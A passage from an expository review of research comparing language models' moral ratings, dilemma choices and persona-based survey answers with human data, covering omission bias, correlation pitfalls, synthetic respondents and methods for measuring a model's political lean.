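Among people, age and sex affected answers the most, and politics had little effect. GPT-4o showed nearly the reverse pattern. It favoured characters of higher social status when given a conservative persona and those of lower status when given a progressive one. Real conservatives and progressives both slightly preferred to save the higher-status character. The model seems to have applied what it had learned about political arguments to a question on which the two sides mostly agree.

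Playing a role did not reliably bring GPT-4o's answers closer to those of the people it was playing. Its default answers were a distance of 0.85 from those of all participants, but its answers as a progressive were 1.16 from those of real progressives. Both distances are far larger than any in the "People" column, so GPT-4o differed more from each human group than opposing human groups differed from each other.

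Llama 2 is missing from the table because it often refused to choose. It gave a clear answer to only 7% of the scenarios when answering as a conservative and 6% when answering as a religious person. All the models in these studies are several generations old, so their scores are mainly of historical interest. The problem of option labels still matters to anyone who repeats the experiment.

### Sacrifice, action and inaction

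In the trolley dilemma, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it to a track where it will kill one. In the footbridge version, the only way to stop it is to push a person onto the track. Psychologists use such cases to measure how far people accept harming one person to save several, and how much it matters to them whether they would do the harm in person. Most people are less willing to push the person than to divert the trolley. *A moral Turing test* compared 30 people with two early versions of GPT-3.5 on dilemmas of this kind and found that the models' answers showed the same difference.

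Famous dilemmas are a weak test of a model because its training data probably includes thousands of discussions of them. Also, the option that saves more lives usually requires someone to act, so a refusal to act could come from a moral rule against killing or from a general preference for doing nothing. Psychologists call the latter omission bias, the tendency to judge a harmful act as worse than an equally harmful failure to act.

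To separate these motives, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, used realistic dilemmas in which acting sometimes broke a moral rule and sometimes did not. Dolan's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice* (2025) describes the paper's four studies. In the first, the researchers gave 13 moral dilemmas to GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5, Llama 3.1 and a representative sample of 285 Americans. The dilemmas included whether to allow medically assisted suicide and whether to report wrongdoing at work. The models favoured inaction more than people did, whether or not acting would break a rule.

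The models also tended to answer "no", however the question was worded. Suppose a model answers "no" 80% of the time to "Should I report my employer?" and 50% of the time to "Should I keep quiet?" It then recommends reporting 20% of the time on the first question and 50% on the second, a 30-point gap that comes from the wording. The average, 35%, is a fairer estimate of how often the model favours reporting, and comparing it with the human figure shows whether the model is more reluctant to act than people are.

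Cheung and colleagues repeated the test with new wordings and 474 more participants. The models again showed both biases, while people's answers stayed fairly stable. In nine further problems that set self-interest against the common good, such as saving water in a drought, the models chose the altruistic option more often than people did. A model that recommends more self-sacrifice than people would accept predicts their behavior poorly.

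In the last study, Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1 to find the source of the biases. The chat-tuned version was strongly biased towards inaction and towards "no". The base model was not, and neither was Centaur, a version tuned on people's answers in psychology experiments. They conclude that training for chatbot use caused the biases. The base model's result alone would be weak evidence for this, because many base models answer surveys almost at random, and such answers show no bias. Centaur's result is better evidence, since it was trained to answer as people do. But all three are versions of one model, so other companies' training may have different effects.

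*OMIT the Action* (2026), an October study of omission bias across several companies' models, criticises this work for using only 13 paired dilemmas and few model families. It also criticises the use of dilemmas from earlier human research, without a systematic way to choose cases likely to reveal the bias. These are good reasons not to assume that the effect is the same size in current models, but they do not explain why people who read the same dilemmas lacked the bias towards "no".

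### Everyday conflicts

Few chatbot users will ever face a trolley dilemma, but many ask about everyday conflicts, such as trouble with a roommate. On the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?", people describe a quarrel and strangers vote on who was in the wrong. This gives researchers a huge number of realistic conflicts with human verdicts. However, the voters are self-selected and hear only one side of the story.

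Models can predict such a crowd's verdicts well, according to the literature review in *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments* (Dillion, Liu and colleagues, 2026). To study the advice that models give, Cheung and colleagues adapted dilemmas from the forum, such as whether to spend time with a partner or with friends, and put them to models and people. 404 Media reports that the dilemmas covered the forum's standard subjects, including pregnancy, roommates and the family dog. Unlike the human participants, the models were still biased towards inaction and towards answering "no".

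Assigning blame for a past act is a different task from advising someone who has not yet decided what to do. A model could predict every verdict on the forum correctly and still advise most users to leave things as they are. For a person deciding whether to confront a friend, this bias toward inaction matters more than the accuracy of the predictions. Cheung and colleagues did not measure whether such advice changes what users do.

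### How a high correlation can hide disagreement

The most widely cited evidence that models share people's moral judgments comes from a simpler task, rating how right or wrong an act is. In a 2023 study led by Danica Dillion, GPT-3.5 rated 464 short scenarios, from yelling at a server to harming another person. Its ratings correlated at 0.95 with people's average ratings, as Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues recount in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025).

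A correlation measures whether two sets of numbers rise and fall together. It takes no account of whether the numbers are equal, and it stays the same if a model doubles all its ratings or adds a point to each. In this invented example, the scale runs from −4 (extremely immoral) to 4 (extremely moral):

| Act | People's average | Model's rating | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −3.0 | −4.0 | −1.0 |
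| B | −2.0 | −3.0 | −1.0 |
| C | −0.5 | +0.5 | +1.0 |
| D | +1.0 | +2.0 | +1.0 |
| E | +2.5 | +3.5 | +1.0 |

The correlation is 0.99, but the model's rating is off by a full point on every act. The model exaggerates how bad the bad acts are and how good the good ones are, and it rates act C as slightly right when people consider it slightly wrong. The average difference is only 0.2 because the errors largely cancel out, so a test for overall bias could also miss the problem.

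Real models have made the same kind of error. Matthew Grizzard and colleagues compared ratings of 60 situations by GPT-4o and the older text-davinci-003 with ratings by 940 people. The models' ratings correlated highly with people's but differed clearly from them in 52 of the 60 situations, according to Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026). The models rated bad acts as worse than people did, and neutral and good acts as better. One model gave only nine different scores and the other 16, while people's averages took 57 different values, so the models gave the same score to acts that people judged quite differently.

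Dillion and colleagues' June 2026 study includes a newer model, GPT-5, although OpenAI has since replaced that too. A sample of 727 Americans, representative by age, gender and ethnicity, rated 144 scenarios. GPT-5's ratings had the highest correlation with theirs, 0.97, but a mean squared error of 1.00, the same as in the invented example. Qwen 3 32B, a smaller open model, had a slightly lower correlation but a mean squared error of 0.57. GPT-5 might therefore suit a researcher who wants the right ranking of acts, but Qwen would be the better choice if the ratings themselves need to be accurate.

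For comparison, when Dillion and colleagues repeatedly split the human participants into two halves, the halves' average ratings differed by about 0.23 points. They found no significant tendency for GPT-5 to rate acts too high or too low overall, but as the example shows, this does not rule out large errors in both directions.

The choice of scenarios also affects the correlation. If a list includes both rescues and assaults, a model can get a high correlation just by telling the two apart. Contested questions are harder. When GPT-4.1 estimated average opinion on family life in 32 countries, its estimates had a correlation of 0.60 with the real averages.

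### Familiar stories with new words

A model might also do well on published scenarios because it recognises them. To test this, Schröder and colleagues changed the meaning of 30 of the 2023 scenarios by altering a few words. The models' ratings of the new versions were much further from people's. Schröder and colleagues argue that models respond to the surface of the text and so do not simulate human psychology.

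Dillion and colleagues reply that some of the new scenarios made little sense. In one, a person "rescued a tree from an injured kitten", and in another, someone closed a lift before an elderly mosquito could get in. Participants found these scenarios more confusing than the originals and disagreed more about them. The models' average error was 1.08 points larger on the new versions than on the originals. The gap fell to 0.63 after the team adjusted for how confusing people found each scenario, and to 0.44 after it also adjusted for how much they disagreed.

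The last figure is not statistically significant, but with only 30 pairs of scenarios, the true gap could be anywhere from −0.21 to 1.08. The adjustment may also remove part of what Schröder and colleagues wanted to measure, because disagreement among people can be a sign that a case is hard. A strange sentence is also a reasonable way to test reading, since most people would notice that the kitten is no longer the one being rescued.

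Stronger evidence comes from scenarios that Dillion and colleagues rewrote to change the meaning while keeping them plausible. The four models' ratings correlated with people's at 0.89 to 0.95 on these, compared with 0.97 to 0.98 on the originals, and the models' errors were not significantly larger. Recognizing the original scenarios may help the models a little, but it cannot be the main reason their ratings correlate with people's.

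### Predicting how much people disagree

An average doesn't show whether people agree. To compare ways of recovering the full spread of opinion, Dillion and colleagues first asked each model to rate every scenario 500 times and treated the ratings as if they came from 500 people. They then used one prompt to ask what proportion of participants would choose each point on the scale. They used another to ask for the standard deviation, which measures how widely participants' answers spread around the average. They combined it with an estimate of the average to generate a bell-shaped distribution, cut off at the ends of the scale.

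The table shows the total variation distance from the real answers, where 0 is a perfect match.

| Model | 500 ratings | Average and standard deviation | Proportions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.54 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.61 | 0.34 | 0.38 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.65 | 0.32 | 0.47 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 0.63 | 0.37 | 0.55 |

Asking about people directly worked better for every model, but the best prompt varied by model. GPT-5 did well with proportions, while Qwen gave usable proportions for only 81 of the 144 scenarios.

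The improvement is real, but the prompts set different tasks. The prompt that Dillion and colleagues repeated 500 times did not mention other people, so the model gave its default answer. With the other prompts, the model had to predict a population's answers. An accurate prediction that a fifth of Americans consider an act acceptable doesn't show whether the model would call it acceptable itself.

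The family questions make a fairer comparison because every prompt was about people. This time the repeated prompt told the model to answer as a randomly chosen participant. The questions came from the International Social Survey Programme, which interviews a representative sample of at least 1,000 adults in each country. Dillion and colleagues selected 38 questions about moral beliefs and based their main results on the 36 with fixed answer options. For all countries together, GPT-4.1's distance from the real answers was 0.52 with the repeated prompt and 0.13 when it was asked for proportions. For Llama 3.3 70B, the distances were 0.55 and 0.24. Giving Llama the personal details of real participants and combining its answers produced a distance of 0.37, better than repetition but worse than asking for proportions.

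The survey data came out after both models' training had ended, so the models could not have memorised these results. However, the models may have learned from publications about earlier rounds, since this was the fifth round of the survey's module on family and gender roles. Their accuracy also varied by country. GPT-4.1's mean squared error for average opinion was 0.25 in the United States, 0.81 in Greece and 0.84 in Japan.

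Good predictions about a population do not carry over to individuals. When Llama answered as a particular participant, the correlation with that person's real answers was only 0.28. The models' confidence was also a poor guide to their accuracy. GPT-5 was less confident about scenarios on which people disagreed more, but its confidence was unrelated to how far its rating was from people's average.

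## Assigning personas and comparing them with real people

Researchers assign personas to models for two purposes. One is to create synthetic respondents, which answer surveys in place of human participants. The other is to find the model's own stance by checking whether its default answers are closer to those it gives as a Democrat or as a Republican. Both uses depend on the personas answering much as real people would, but researchers check this far more often for synthetic respondents.

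### How a persona is supplied

A researcher can describe the same person to a model in several ways. The examples in this table describe an invented voter.

| Format | What the prompt might contain |
|---|---|
| Role instruction | "Answer as a Republican voter." |
| Prior survey answer | Asked which party she leans towards, this person answered "Republican". |
| Short biography | "You are a 70-year-old widow from Ohio who ran a bakery and usually votes Republican." |
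| Full individual profile | Age, education, income, religion, job and other details, as recorded for one real survey participant |

In *Persona Perspectives*, Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026) used a one-line role instruction, "Respond as an American conservative Republican." In *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models*, each persona consisted of a real participant's answers to five other questions from the same survey. In *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament*, Kreutner, Lutz and Strohmaier (2025) described each politician with either a list of attributes, such as age, country and party, or a summary of their Wikipedia article. In *Plausible but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) used profiles of Lithuanian employees with eleven details, including education, years in the job and how much their workplace had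 recently changed.

More detail doesn't always help. The two larger models that Kreutner and colleagues tested predicted votes slightly better from the short list than from the biography, while the smallest did better with the biography. In an experiment by Luz de Araujo and colleagues on tasks with correct answers, adding an irrelevant name or favourite colour lowered models' performance by up to 30 percentage points, according to the literature review in *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment*.

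### Synthetic respondents

Argyle and colleagues made the best-known case for synthetic respondents in *Out of One, Many* (2023). They gave GPT-3 demographic profiles of Americans and called its answers "silicon samples". According to Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, on several political attitudes these answers differed between groups in the same direction as real people's. If such samples were accurate, a researcher could test a questionnaire without recruiting anyone, or study people who are hard to reach.

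Bisbee and colleagues objected in *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?* (2024) that a synthetic sample can have the right averages and still be misleading. According to Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė's summary in *Probable but Not Valid* (2026), the answers in their synthetic samples varied too little, and regressions run on them gave different results from regressions run on human answers. A regression estimates how an answer changes with age, party or another trait, which is often what a social scientist wants to know. Bisbee and colleagues suggested running the same analysis on human data as a check.

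A model could produce all of these symptoms just by giving every persona the most popular answer in its party. For example, if a survey has equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, and 60% of the Democrats and 40% of the Republicans support a policy, such a model would produce the second row of this table.

| | Democrats in support | Republicans in support | Everyone | Gap between parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
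| People | 60% | 40% | 50% | 20 points |
| Synthetic respondents | 100% | 0% | 50% | 100 points |

Overall support is exactly right, but the answers show no disagreement within each party, which is called flattening. The gap between the parties is five times too large, which is a form of caricature. A regression on these answers would make party look decisive when it is only a moderate influence.

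Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2025) argued that models flatten identity groups in this way. According to Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, Wang and colleagues found that prompts naming a single trait produced only a few generic characters. GPT-4o's personas were also caricatures in the self-driving-car dilemmas, where its conservatives and progressives were four times as far apart as real ones.

How much this matters depends on the purpose. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė point out that a pilot study may need only the direction of an effect to be right, while calculating how many participants to recruit also requires the right effect size and spread of answers. Replacing the human sample altogether requires everything to be right.

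### Questions that divide people

Some researchers have found personas useful and others have not. *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment*, from September 2026, tests whether their usefulness depends on how much people disagree about the question. Six open models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, predicted people's answers to four American and German surveys. From each survey, the researchers chose the ten questions with the most varied answers and the ten with the least varied.

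For questions with unordered options, they measured variation with entropy. For ordered scales, they used a measure called dissention:

$$\mathrm{Dis} = -\sum_i p_i \log_2\!\left(1 - \frac{|x_i - \mu|}{d}\right)$$

Here *p* is the share of people who chose an option, *x* is the option's position on the scale, *μ* is the average position and *d* is the distance between the two ends of the scale. If everyone gives the same answer, dissention is 0. On a five-point scale, it is 0.19 when people split evenly between "agree" and "strongly agree", and 1 when they split evenly between the two extremes. Entropy is the same for both splits.

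With personas, the models' predicted distributions were closer to the real ones on questions that divided people than on questions where people agreed. Without personas, the pattern was reversed, probably because the models then tend to repeat the majority's answer. Doing so gives a distribution close to the real one when almost everyone agrees but far from it when opinion is split. Personas probably make the models' answers vary more.

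Personas did not necessarily make predictions worse where people agreed. The researchers tried six ways of choosing the five attributes, and with each of them, personas matched people better on average than using no persona. The study also compared only the totals for the whole population. In the example of the two parties, swapping the Democrats' and Republicans' answers would leave overall support at 50%, so a model can get the total right while getting each party's answers wrong.

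Some of the benefit could therefore come from variety rather than from accurate information about each person. A test with randomly chosen attributes would help to separate the two, but the researchers acknowledge that they did not run one. There is indirect evidence that the information matters, because the five attributes most strongly correlated with the target question gave the best results, better than attributes the models had picked themselves. But calculating the correlations requires a survey that has already asked people the same question or a similar one.

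### An audit against a simple statistical model

In August 2026, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė tested whether synthetic respondents behave like a human sample in a full psychological survey. The human sample was 263 Lithuanian employees who had answered 68 questions about their work performance, engagement and attitudes to change. The researchers gave 37 models the profiles of 100 of these employees and had the models fill in the questionnaire.

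They then scored each synthetic sample from 0 to 1 on its similarity to the human one. The score covers the distribution of answers to each question, the correlations between questions, how consistently respondents answer related questions, and differences between groups. It also covers an indirect effect from the original survey, in which attitudes to change influence performance through engagement.

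For comparison, they used a Gaussian copula, a statistical model that learns how often people choose each answer and how answers to different questions correlate, then generates artificial respondents with the same properties. It contains no language model, and they fitted it only to employees outside the group of 100.

| Source of the answers | Similarity score |
|---|---|
| The same 100 people's real answers | 0.89 |
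| Gaussian copula | 0.82 |
| Best of the 37 language models | 0.81 |

The best language model therefore only matched the copula, which uses no background knowledge about Lithuania, work or people. Language models can still be useful for a new questionnaire, because the copula needs real people's answers to exactly the same questionnaire, and the researcher doesn't have them yet. But a researcher who already has a modest sample may gain little from adding synthetic respondents.

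The October follow-up, *Probable but Not Valid*, revised the scoring and added newer models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. The best model scored 0.813 and the copula scored 0.824, but the copula had an advantage because the human reference included the people it was fitted to. In each of the ten product lines, the newest release failed to beat any earlier one by more than chance could explain, and in five lines it scored lower. A second sample of 100 real people scored below the best models, so with samples of this size the score can't show whether a good model is worse than real respondents.

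The individual faults are therefore more informative than the overall score. In the original audit, a simple classifier could tell every model's answers from people's, with a median score of 0.99, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. A typical synthetic respondent's answers had a standard deviation of 0.79, compared with 1.19 for a typical person's. The synthetic data also produced significant indirect effects on four of seven paths where the human data showed none, so a researcher relying on it would have reported four unsupported findings.

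The personas in Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė's study flattened people but did not exaggerate the differences between groups. The researchers changed a single detail in a profile and measured how far the models' answers moved. Changing whether the employee was a manager moved them by 0.49 human standard deviations, close to the real difference of 0.46 between managers and other employees. Changing education moved them by 0.33, less than the real difference of 0.44. The personas may have avoided caricature because they were built from full profiles rather than a party label alone, or because workplace questions attract fewer stereotypes than political ones.

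### Predicting one person

A persona can't predict an individual's answers more accurately than its description allows. In the follow-up audit, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė predicted people's answers with an ordinary regression on the same profile details. The regression predicted only 1.0% better than the answer frequencies of other employees. The profiles contained very little information about how someone would answer, so even a perfect model could not have predicted individuals well from them.

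Party affiliation is much more informative about political votes. Kreutner and colleagues had models vote as 710 members of the European Parliament on 47 proposals from 2024. The best model scored a weighted F1 of 0.793, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.666 for always predicting the most common vote. A member's national party was the most useful detail. Predictions were best for the Greens and the groups near the centre, and worst for those on the far left and right. The model almost never predicted an abstention.

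Another approach is to train a model on one person's past answers. In *Reasoning Boosts Opinion Alignment in LLMs*, Berdoz, Billeter and colleagues (2026) trained a separate model for each of 18 Swiss election candidates and 21 American voters. Each model learned to write a short argument and then an answer, and received a reward when the answer matched the person's. The researchers then tested each model on 12 questions it had not seen.

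The best method scored 71 out of 100 for the Swiss candidates and 45 for the American voters. Random answers would score 50 and 33, because the Swiss questions had two possible answers and the American ones had three, so the gap between the two scores exaggerates the difference in difficulty. Some bias remained after training, as the models of the Swiss candidates were more centrist and more conservative than the candidates themselves.

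### Asking for the distribution instead

Pollsters usually want to know what share of a group holds a view, which doesn't require simulating individuals. *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (Gong, Sanders and Schneier, March 2026) compared two ways of using GPT-4o mini to estimate that share. One was to have it answer 20 times as a member of the group, and the other was to ask it once what percentage of the group would choose each option.

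The human answers came from the 2022 Cooperative Election Study, a survey of about 60,000 Americans. The test covered 84 political questions and 20 groups defined by ideology, gender and race, such as very conservative white women. In 77% of the 1,680 combinations, the requested percentages were closer to the real distribution than the personas' answers were. The average Wasserstein distance from people's answers was about 0.09 for the requested percentages and about 0.20 for the personas.

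The personas failed mainly because they often gave the same answer all 20 times. This helped only where the real group was nearly unanimous, because the requested percentages were then too spread out. The comparison also put personas at somewhat of a disadvantage, because all 20 simulated members of a group had the same short description. Giving each one a different full profile, as other researchers do, would probably have produced more varied answers.

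The errors in the requested percentages were also easier to predict. A regression using only the wording of a question and the group explained about half of the variation in the distance on questions that were not used to fit it. For the repeated personas, the same kind of regression was less accurate than assuming an average error every time. Pollsters could use such predictions to decide which questions still need human participants. Conservative groups would be among the first to survey, since the model's estimates of their average opinions were the least accurate.

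Gong and colleagues tested only one model, which is now old, and its training data may have included summaries of the survey. But Meister and colleagues and Dillion and colleagues also found that models describe a group's answers better than they simulate them.

A list of percentages contains no individuals, however, so a researcher can't use it to find out whether the people who oppose abortion also support the death penalty, or to ask a simulated voter a follow-up question. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė found a similar trade-off in 14 "decision models", a new kind that returns a probability for every point on a scale instead of text. Averaged over respondents, these probabilities matched the human distributions much better than the models' single rounded answers did. But 33 of the 47 ordinary language models reproduced the pattern of correlations between questions better than any decision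 model.

### Personas as a yardstick for the default answer

Motoki, Pinho Neto and Rodrigues (2023), in *More human than human*, used personas to measure political bias in ChatGPT without a human reference. Their reasoning was that an unbiased model's default answers should resemble neither party's more than the other's. The procedure had four steps:

1. For each of the 62 statements in the Political Compass Test, obtain the model's own answer, an average Democrat's and an average Republican's, scored from 0 ("strongly disagree") to 3 ("strongly agree").
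2. Repeat the whole questionnaire 100 times, with the statements in a new random order each time.
3. Average the 100 answers to each statement, separately for the default and for each persona.
4. Calculate the correlation between the 62 default averages and the 62 averages of each persona.

| Persona | Correlation with the default answers |
|---|---|
| Average Democrat | 0.96 |
| Radical Democrat | 0.94 |
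| Average Republican | −0.12 |
| Radical Republican | −0.86 |

The default answers also correlated at 0.97 with those of a supporter of Lula, Brazil's left-wing president, and at 0.98 with those of a supporter of the British Labour Party. As a check, Motoki and colleagues used politically neutral statements, such as one about preferring to watch films at home rather than in the cinema. The default answers to these correlated strongly with both parties' answers, which suggests that the party labels alone did not create the difference.

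The correlation of 0.96 means that the default agreed most with the statements that the model's Democrat agreed with most. Their answers were also close. According to the paper's online appendix, *ChatGPT answers*, the average default answer differed from the Democrat's by about 0.18 points per statement and from the Republican's by about 0.65. The paper gives the average disagreement with the Republican as 1.68, but that number is only the point where the regression line crosses zero.

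### The order of the parties

The appendix also prints the prompt, a single request for a list with four items per statement: the statement, "your choice", an average Democrat's choice and an average Republican's choice. The model therefore gave all three answers in the same conversation, with the Democrat's always directly after its own.

This order mattered a great deal. *Does ChatGPT have a liberal bias?* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2023) reports a test by Colin Fraser, who reversed the parties in the prompt. The model's "own" answers then agreed with the Republican's most of the time. Randomising the order of the statements could not have revealed this, because the order of the parties stayed the same. The neutral statements used the same layout, so the strong correlations on them could also come from the model repeating its previous answer.

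Narayanan and Kapoor also object that the paper tested text-davinci-003, which was not the model behind ChatGPT. When they put the 62 statements to ChatGPT directly, GPT-4 declined to give an opinion on 84% of them and GPT-3.5 on 53%. Requiring a multiple-choice answer raised the share of direct answers to about 80% for both models. The original study's prompt never produced a refusal, probably because it required a fixed output format.

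### When the yardstick is a caricature

Separate conversations and a random order would fix the prompt. Narayanan and Kapoor's more basic objection is that the model supplied the Democrat's and the Republican's answers as well as its own, and nobody checked the two personas' answers against those of real voters. The study therefore compared the default answers only with the model's idea of a Democrat, which may be a caricature.

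The mathematics of correlation shows how far an inaccurate persona can mislead. Let *a* be the correlation between the default answers and the persona's, and *b* the correlation between the persona's answers and those of real party members. The correlation *r* between the default answers and the real members' must then lie in this range:

$$ab - \sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)} \;\le\; r \;\le\; ab + \sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)}$$

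If both personas correlated with real party members at 0.6 (an invented figure), the default's correlation with real Democrats could be anywhere from 0.35 to 0.80 when *a* is 0.96, and its correlation with real Republicans could be anywhere from −0.87 to 0.72 when *a* is −0.12. The default could therefore be closer to real Republicans than to real Democrats, despite the results in the table.

Exaggerating every answer in proportion doesn't lower a persona's correlation with real people's answers. The correlation falls when the persona takes the wrong side on some issues, or treats the two parties as opposed where they mostly agree. The Republican persona shows signs of such mistakes. On the four-point scale, it agreed less than the Democratic persona that the rich are taxed too highly, with an average of 1.06 against 1.50. In a separate run on a ten-point scale, the Republican persona agreed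 more, as expected.

Motoki and colleagues also had the model answer as members of various professions. Its answers as a soldier correlated more with its answers as a Democrat than with its answers as a Republican, although American soldiers and veterans lean Republican. They take this as further evidence of a bias towards Democrats. The result is equally good evidence that the model's personas are unreliable, which weakens the main comparison.

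If models play Democrats better than Republicans, the Republican persona can make any set of default answers look far from those of real Republicans. Smith-Vaniz and colleagues found that, on moral foundations, models matched real liberals much better than real conservatives.

The direction of the finding is still probably right. Santurkar and colleagues also found the same model closer to real Democrats than to real Republicans, but their agreement scores (0.718 for Democrats and 0.679 for Republicans) are much closer together than the persona scores (0.96 and −0.12). The questions and formulas differ, so the numbers are not directly comparable, but the comparison with personas probably made the lean look larger than it was. A later paper, *Assessing political bias and value misalignment in generative artificial intelligence* (Motoki, Pinho Neto and Rangel, 2025), reports that ChatGPT's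 values also differ from those of the average American.

### Default votes in the European Parliament

Kreutner and colleagues avoided the problem by comparing default answers with the recorded positions of real parties. Besides testing personas, they had each model vote on the 47 proposals as "a helpful assistant". Llama3-70B and Qwen-72B voted for all but four, which put both models closest to the centre-left Socialists and Democrats and to the liberal group Renew. The smaller Qwen-7B supported 39 proposals, opposed three and abstained on five, which put it closest to the Greens. The researchers interpret these results as the progressive, centre-left lean that others have found.

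A habit of voting yes would produce much the same result. About 77% of the real votes were in favour, so a model that approves nearly everything must agree most with the groups that usually vote with the majority. Mistral did the opposite on the Swiss referendums, where rejecting most proposals reduced its agreement with the left.

The way the proposals were presented may have encouraged approval. The models learned about each proposal from speeches by representatives of the political groups, with names removed. About two thirds of the speeches were favourable. When the researchers replaced the speeches with versions that argued the opposite side, Llama3-70B's votes in favour fell from 43 to 32, but those of both Qwen models stayed the same. About a quarter of Llama's "default" support therefore depended on which side most of the speeches took. Qwen's unchanged votes could reflect firm views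 on the proposals or a tendency to vote yes regardless of the arguments.

### What a persona changes inside the model

All these comparisons look only at the model's answers. Kozlowski and colleagues, in a study from November 2026, examined what a role instruction does to a model's internal representations. As a model processes text, it represents each word as a long list of numbers, which can be treated as a position in a space with thousands of dimensions. The researchers averaged the differences between ten pairs of opposite words to find a direction in this space that runs from "bad" to "good", and they found another from "conservative" to "liberal" in the same way. They then checked where 9,493 common words lay along both directions.

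In Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, a word's position on the political direction had almost no correlation with its position on the moral one (0.02) when the prompt contained no persona instruction. When the prompt told the model to respond as a liberal Democrat, words nearer "liberal" were also nearer "good" (0.75), and the conservative instruction had the same effect for words nearer "conservative" (0.79). These one-sentence instructions changed how the model's concepts relate to each other, including many that are not openly political, such as "hard", which moved closer to "good" under the conservative persona.

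The same changes appeared in other models. The differences between the liberal and conservative personas were similar across eight models, with an average correlation of 0.84 between any two models. Different developers' models therefore seem to have learned much the same idea of an American liberal and an American conservative. If that idea is a caricature, comparing one model's persona with another's would not reveal it.

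The differences also resembled those between two simple language models that the researchers had trained, one on liberal and the other on conservative news, podcasts and campaign emails (0.64). The caricature may come from this kind of text. People who write campaign emails are more partisan than most voters, so a persona that draws on their writing would be too. This is a guess, because Kozlowski and colleagues did not compare the personas with ordinary voters.

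The study also suggests a limit to measuring a model's politics by comparing it with personas. With no instruction, Llama tended to endorse liberal positions, so Motoki and colleagues' method would probably show that its answers were close to those of its own liberal persona. But the persona associated "liberal" with "good" internally, and Llama without instructions did not. A model's default answers can correlate highly with those of its Democrat persona even when it arrives at them differently, so a match does not show that the model is playing a Democrat by default.

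## Separating a model's own stance from noise and response habits

Comparisons with people and personas can show which way a model leans, but not whether the lean is specific to that model. In CivAI's demo, nearly every model chose Gandhi as its favourite person, so that choice doesn't distinguish those models from one another. Grok 4.1 Fast chose Elon Musk in all ten runs, which looks like a stance specific to that model.

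To be sure that an answer reflects a model's own stance, a researcher has to rule out other explanations. Other models must answer the question differently. The model must also differ from them more on this question than it does in general, because a model that agrees with everything will stand out on every question. It should give the same answer when asked again, and when the question is reworded without changing its meaning. In the demo, Grok met the conditions about other models and repetition, but all ten runs used the same wording, so they can't show whether it would make the same choice if the question were reworded.

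### Taking an answer apart

Psychologists have the same problem with people's questionnaire answers, and they deal with it by splitting each answer into parts. Kriegmair and Wulff (2026), in *Machine individuality*, applied the method to language models. If model *j* answers question *i* for the *k*-th time, its answer is

$$y_{ijk} = \mu + \tau_i + \beta_j + \iota_{ij} + \epsilon_{ijk}$$

Here *μ* is the mean of all the answers. The question effect *τ* is shared by all the models, since some statements attract more agreement than others. The general bias *β* is how far a model's answers are, on average, above or below the other models' answers. The idiosyncrasy *ι* is how the model departs from the others on this particular question, and *ε* is noise, which changes with each answer.

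Suppose three models answer three questions on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Average | General bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 7 | 5 | 3 | 5 | +1 |
| Model B | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Model C | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| Average | 5 | 4 | 3 | 4 | |
| Question effect | +1 | 0 | −1 | | |

Subtracting the overall mean, the question effect and the general bias from each answer leaves this:

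| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| Model B | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| Model C | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Models B and C both answer 4 to question 1, but this doesn't show that they share a stance on it. C answers a point below average on every question, so a 4 is what we would expect from its general bias. B has no general bias, and its 4 is a point lower than expected on this question.

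With only one answer per question, any remaining difference could also be noise. If a model's answers to the same question have a standard deviation of 1, a single answer could easily differ by one point by chance. The average of 25 answers has a standard error of 0.2, so chance would be unlikely to explain a one-point difference in that average.

A model's idiosyncrasy also depends on which other models are in the comparison. Without A, C's idiosyncrasy becomes +0.5, 0 and −0.5, although C's answers are unchanged.

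The general bias covers only habits that move every answer by the same amount. Model B chose the middle of the scale every time, which is also a response style, and A may just use more of the scale than the others. If the formula also let the shared pattern stretch or shrink for each model, it would double the pattern for A, flatten it completely for B and leave it unchanged for C, and no idiosyncrasy would remain. Three questions aren't enough to distinguish these habits from real stances. Many questions on different subjects can help, because a model that habitually avoids extreme answers should do so on all of them.

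A political lean can end up in either term. If all three statements are left-wing, a left-wing model and a model that agrees with everything will both have a positive general bias. If question 1 is left-wing and question 3 is right-wing, a habit of agreeing raises both answers, while a left-wing stance raises the first and lowers the third, as with model A. Faulborn and colleagues' reversed statements are therefore useful for separating a political stance from a habit of agreeing.

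### Ten models and 107,083 words

Kriegmair and Wulff asked ten open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, to rate single words instead of answering opinion questions. The models rated 107,083 words on 14 scales, such as how positive, concrete or masculine each word is. Each model rated every word five times on each scale, which gave about 74.9 million usable ratings.

On average, the words' shared effects accounted for 32.1% of the variance in the ratings, idiosyncrasy for 16.9%, and general bias and noise for the remaining 51%. Idiosyncrasy ranged from 4.8% on the positive–negative scale, where the models largely agreed, to 34.0% on the masculine–feminine scale.

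Kriegmair and Wulff tested whether noise alone could produce these figures by running the same analysis on artificial ratings generated without idiosyncrasy. In 100 simulations per scale, the estimated share of variance due to idiosyncrasy never exceeded 0.033%.

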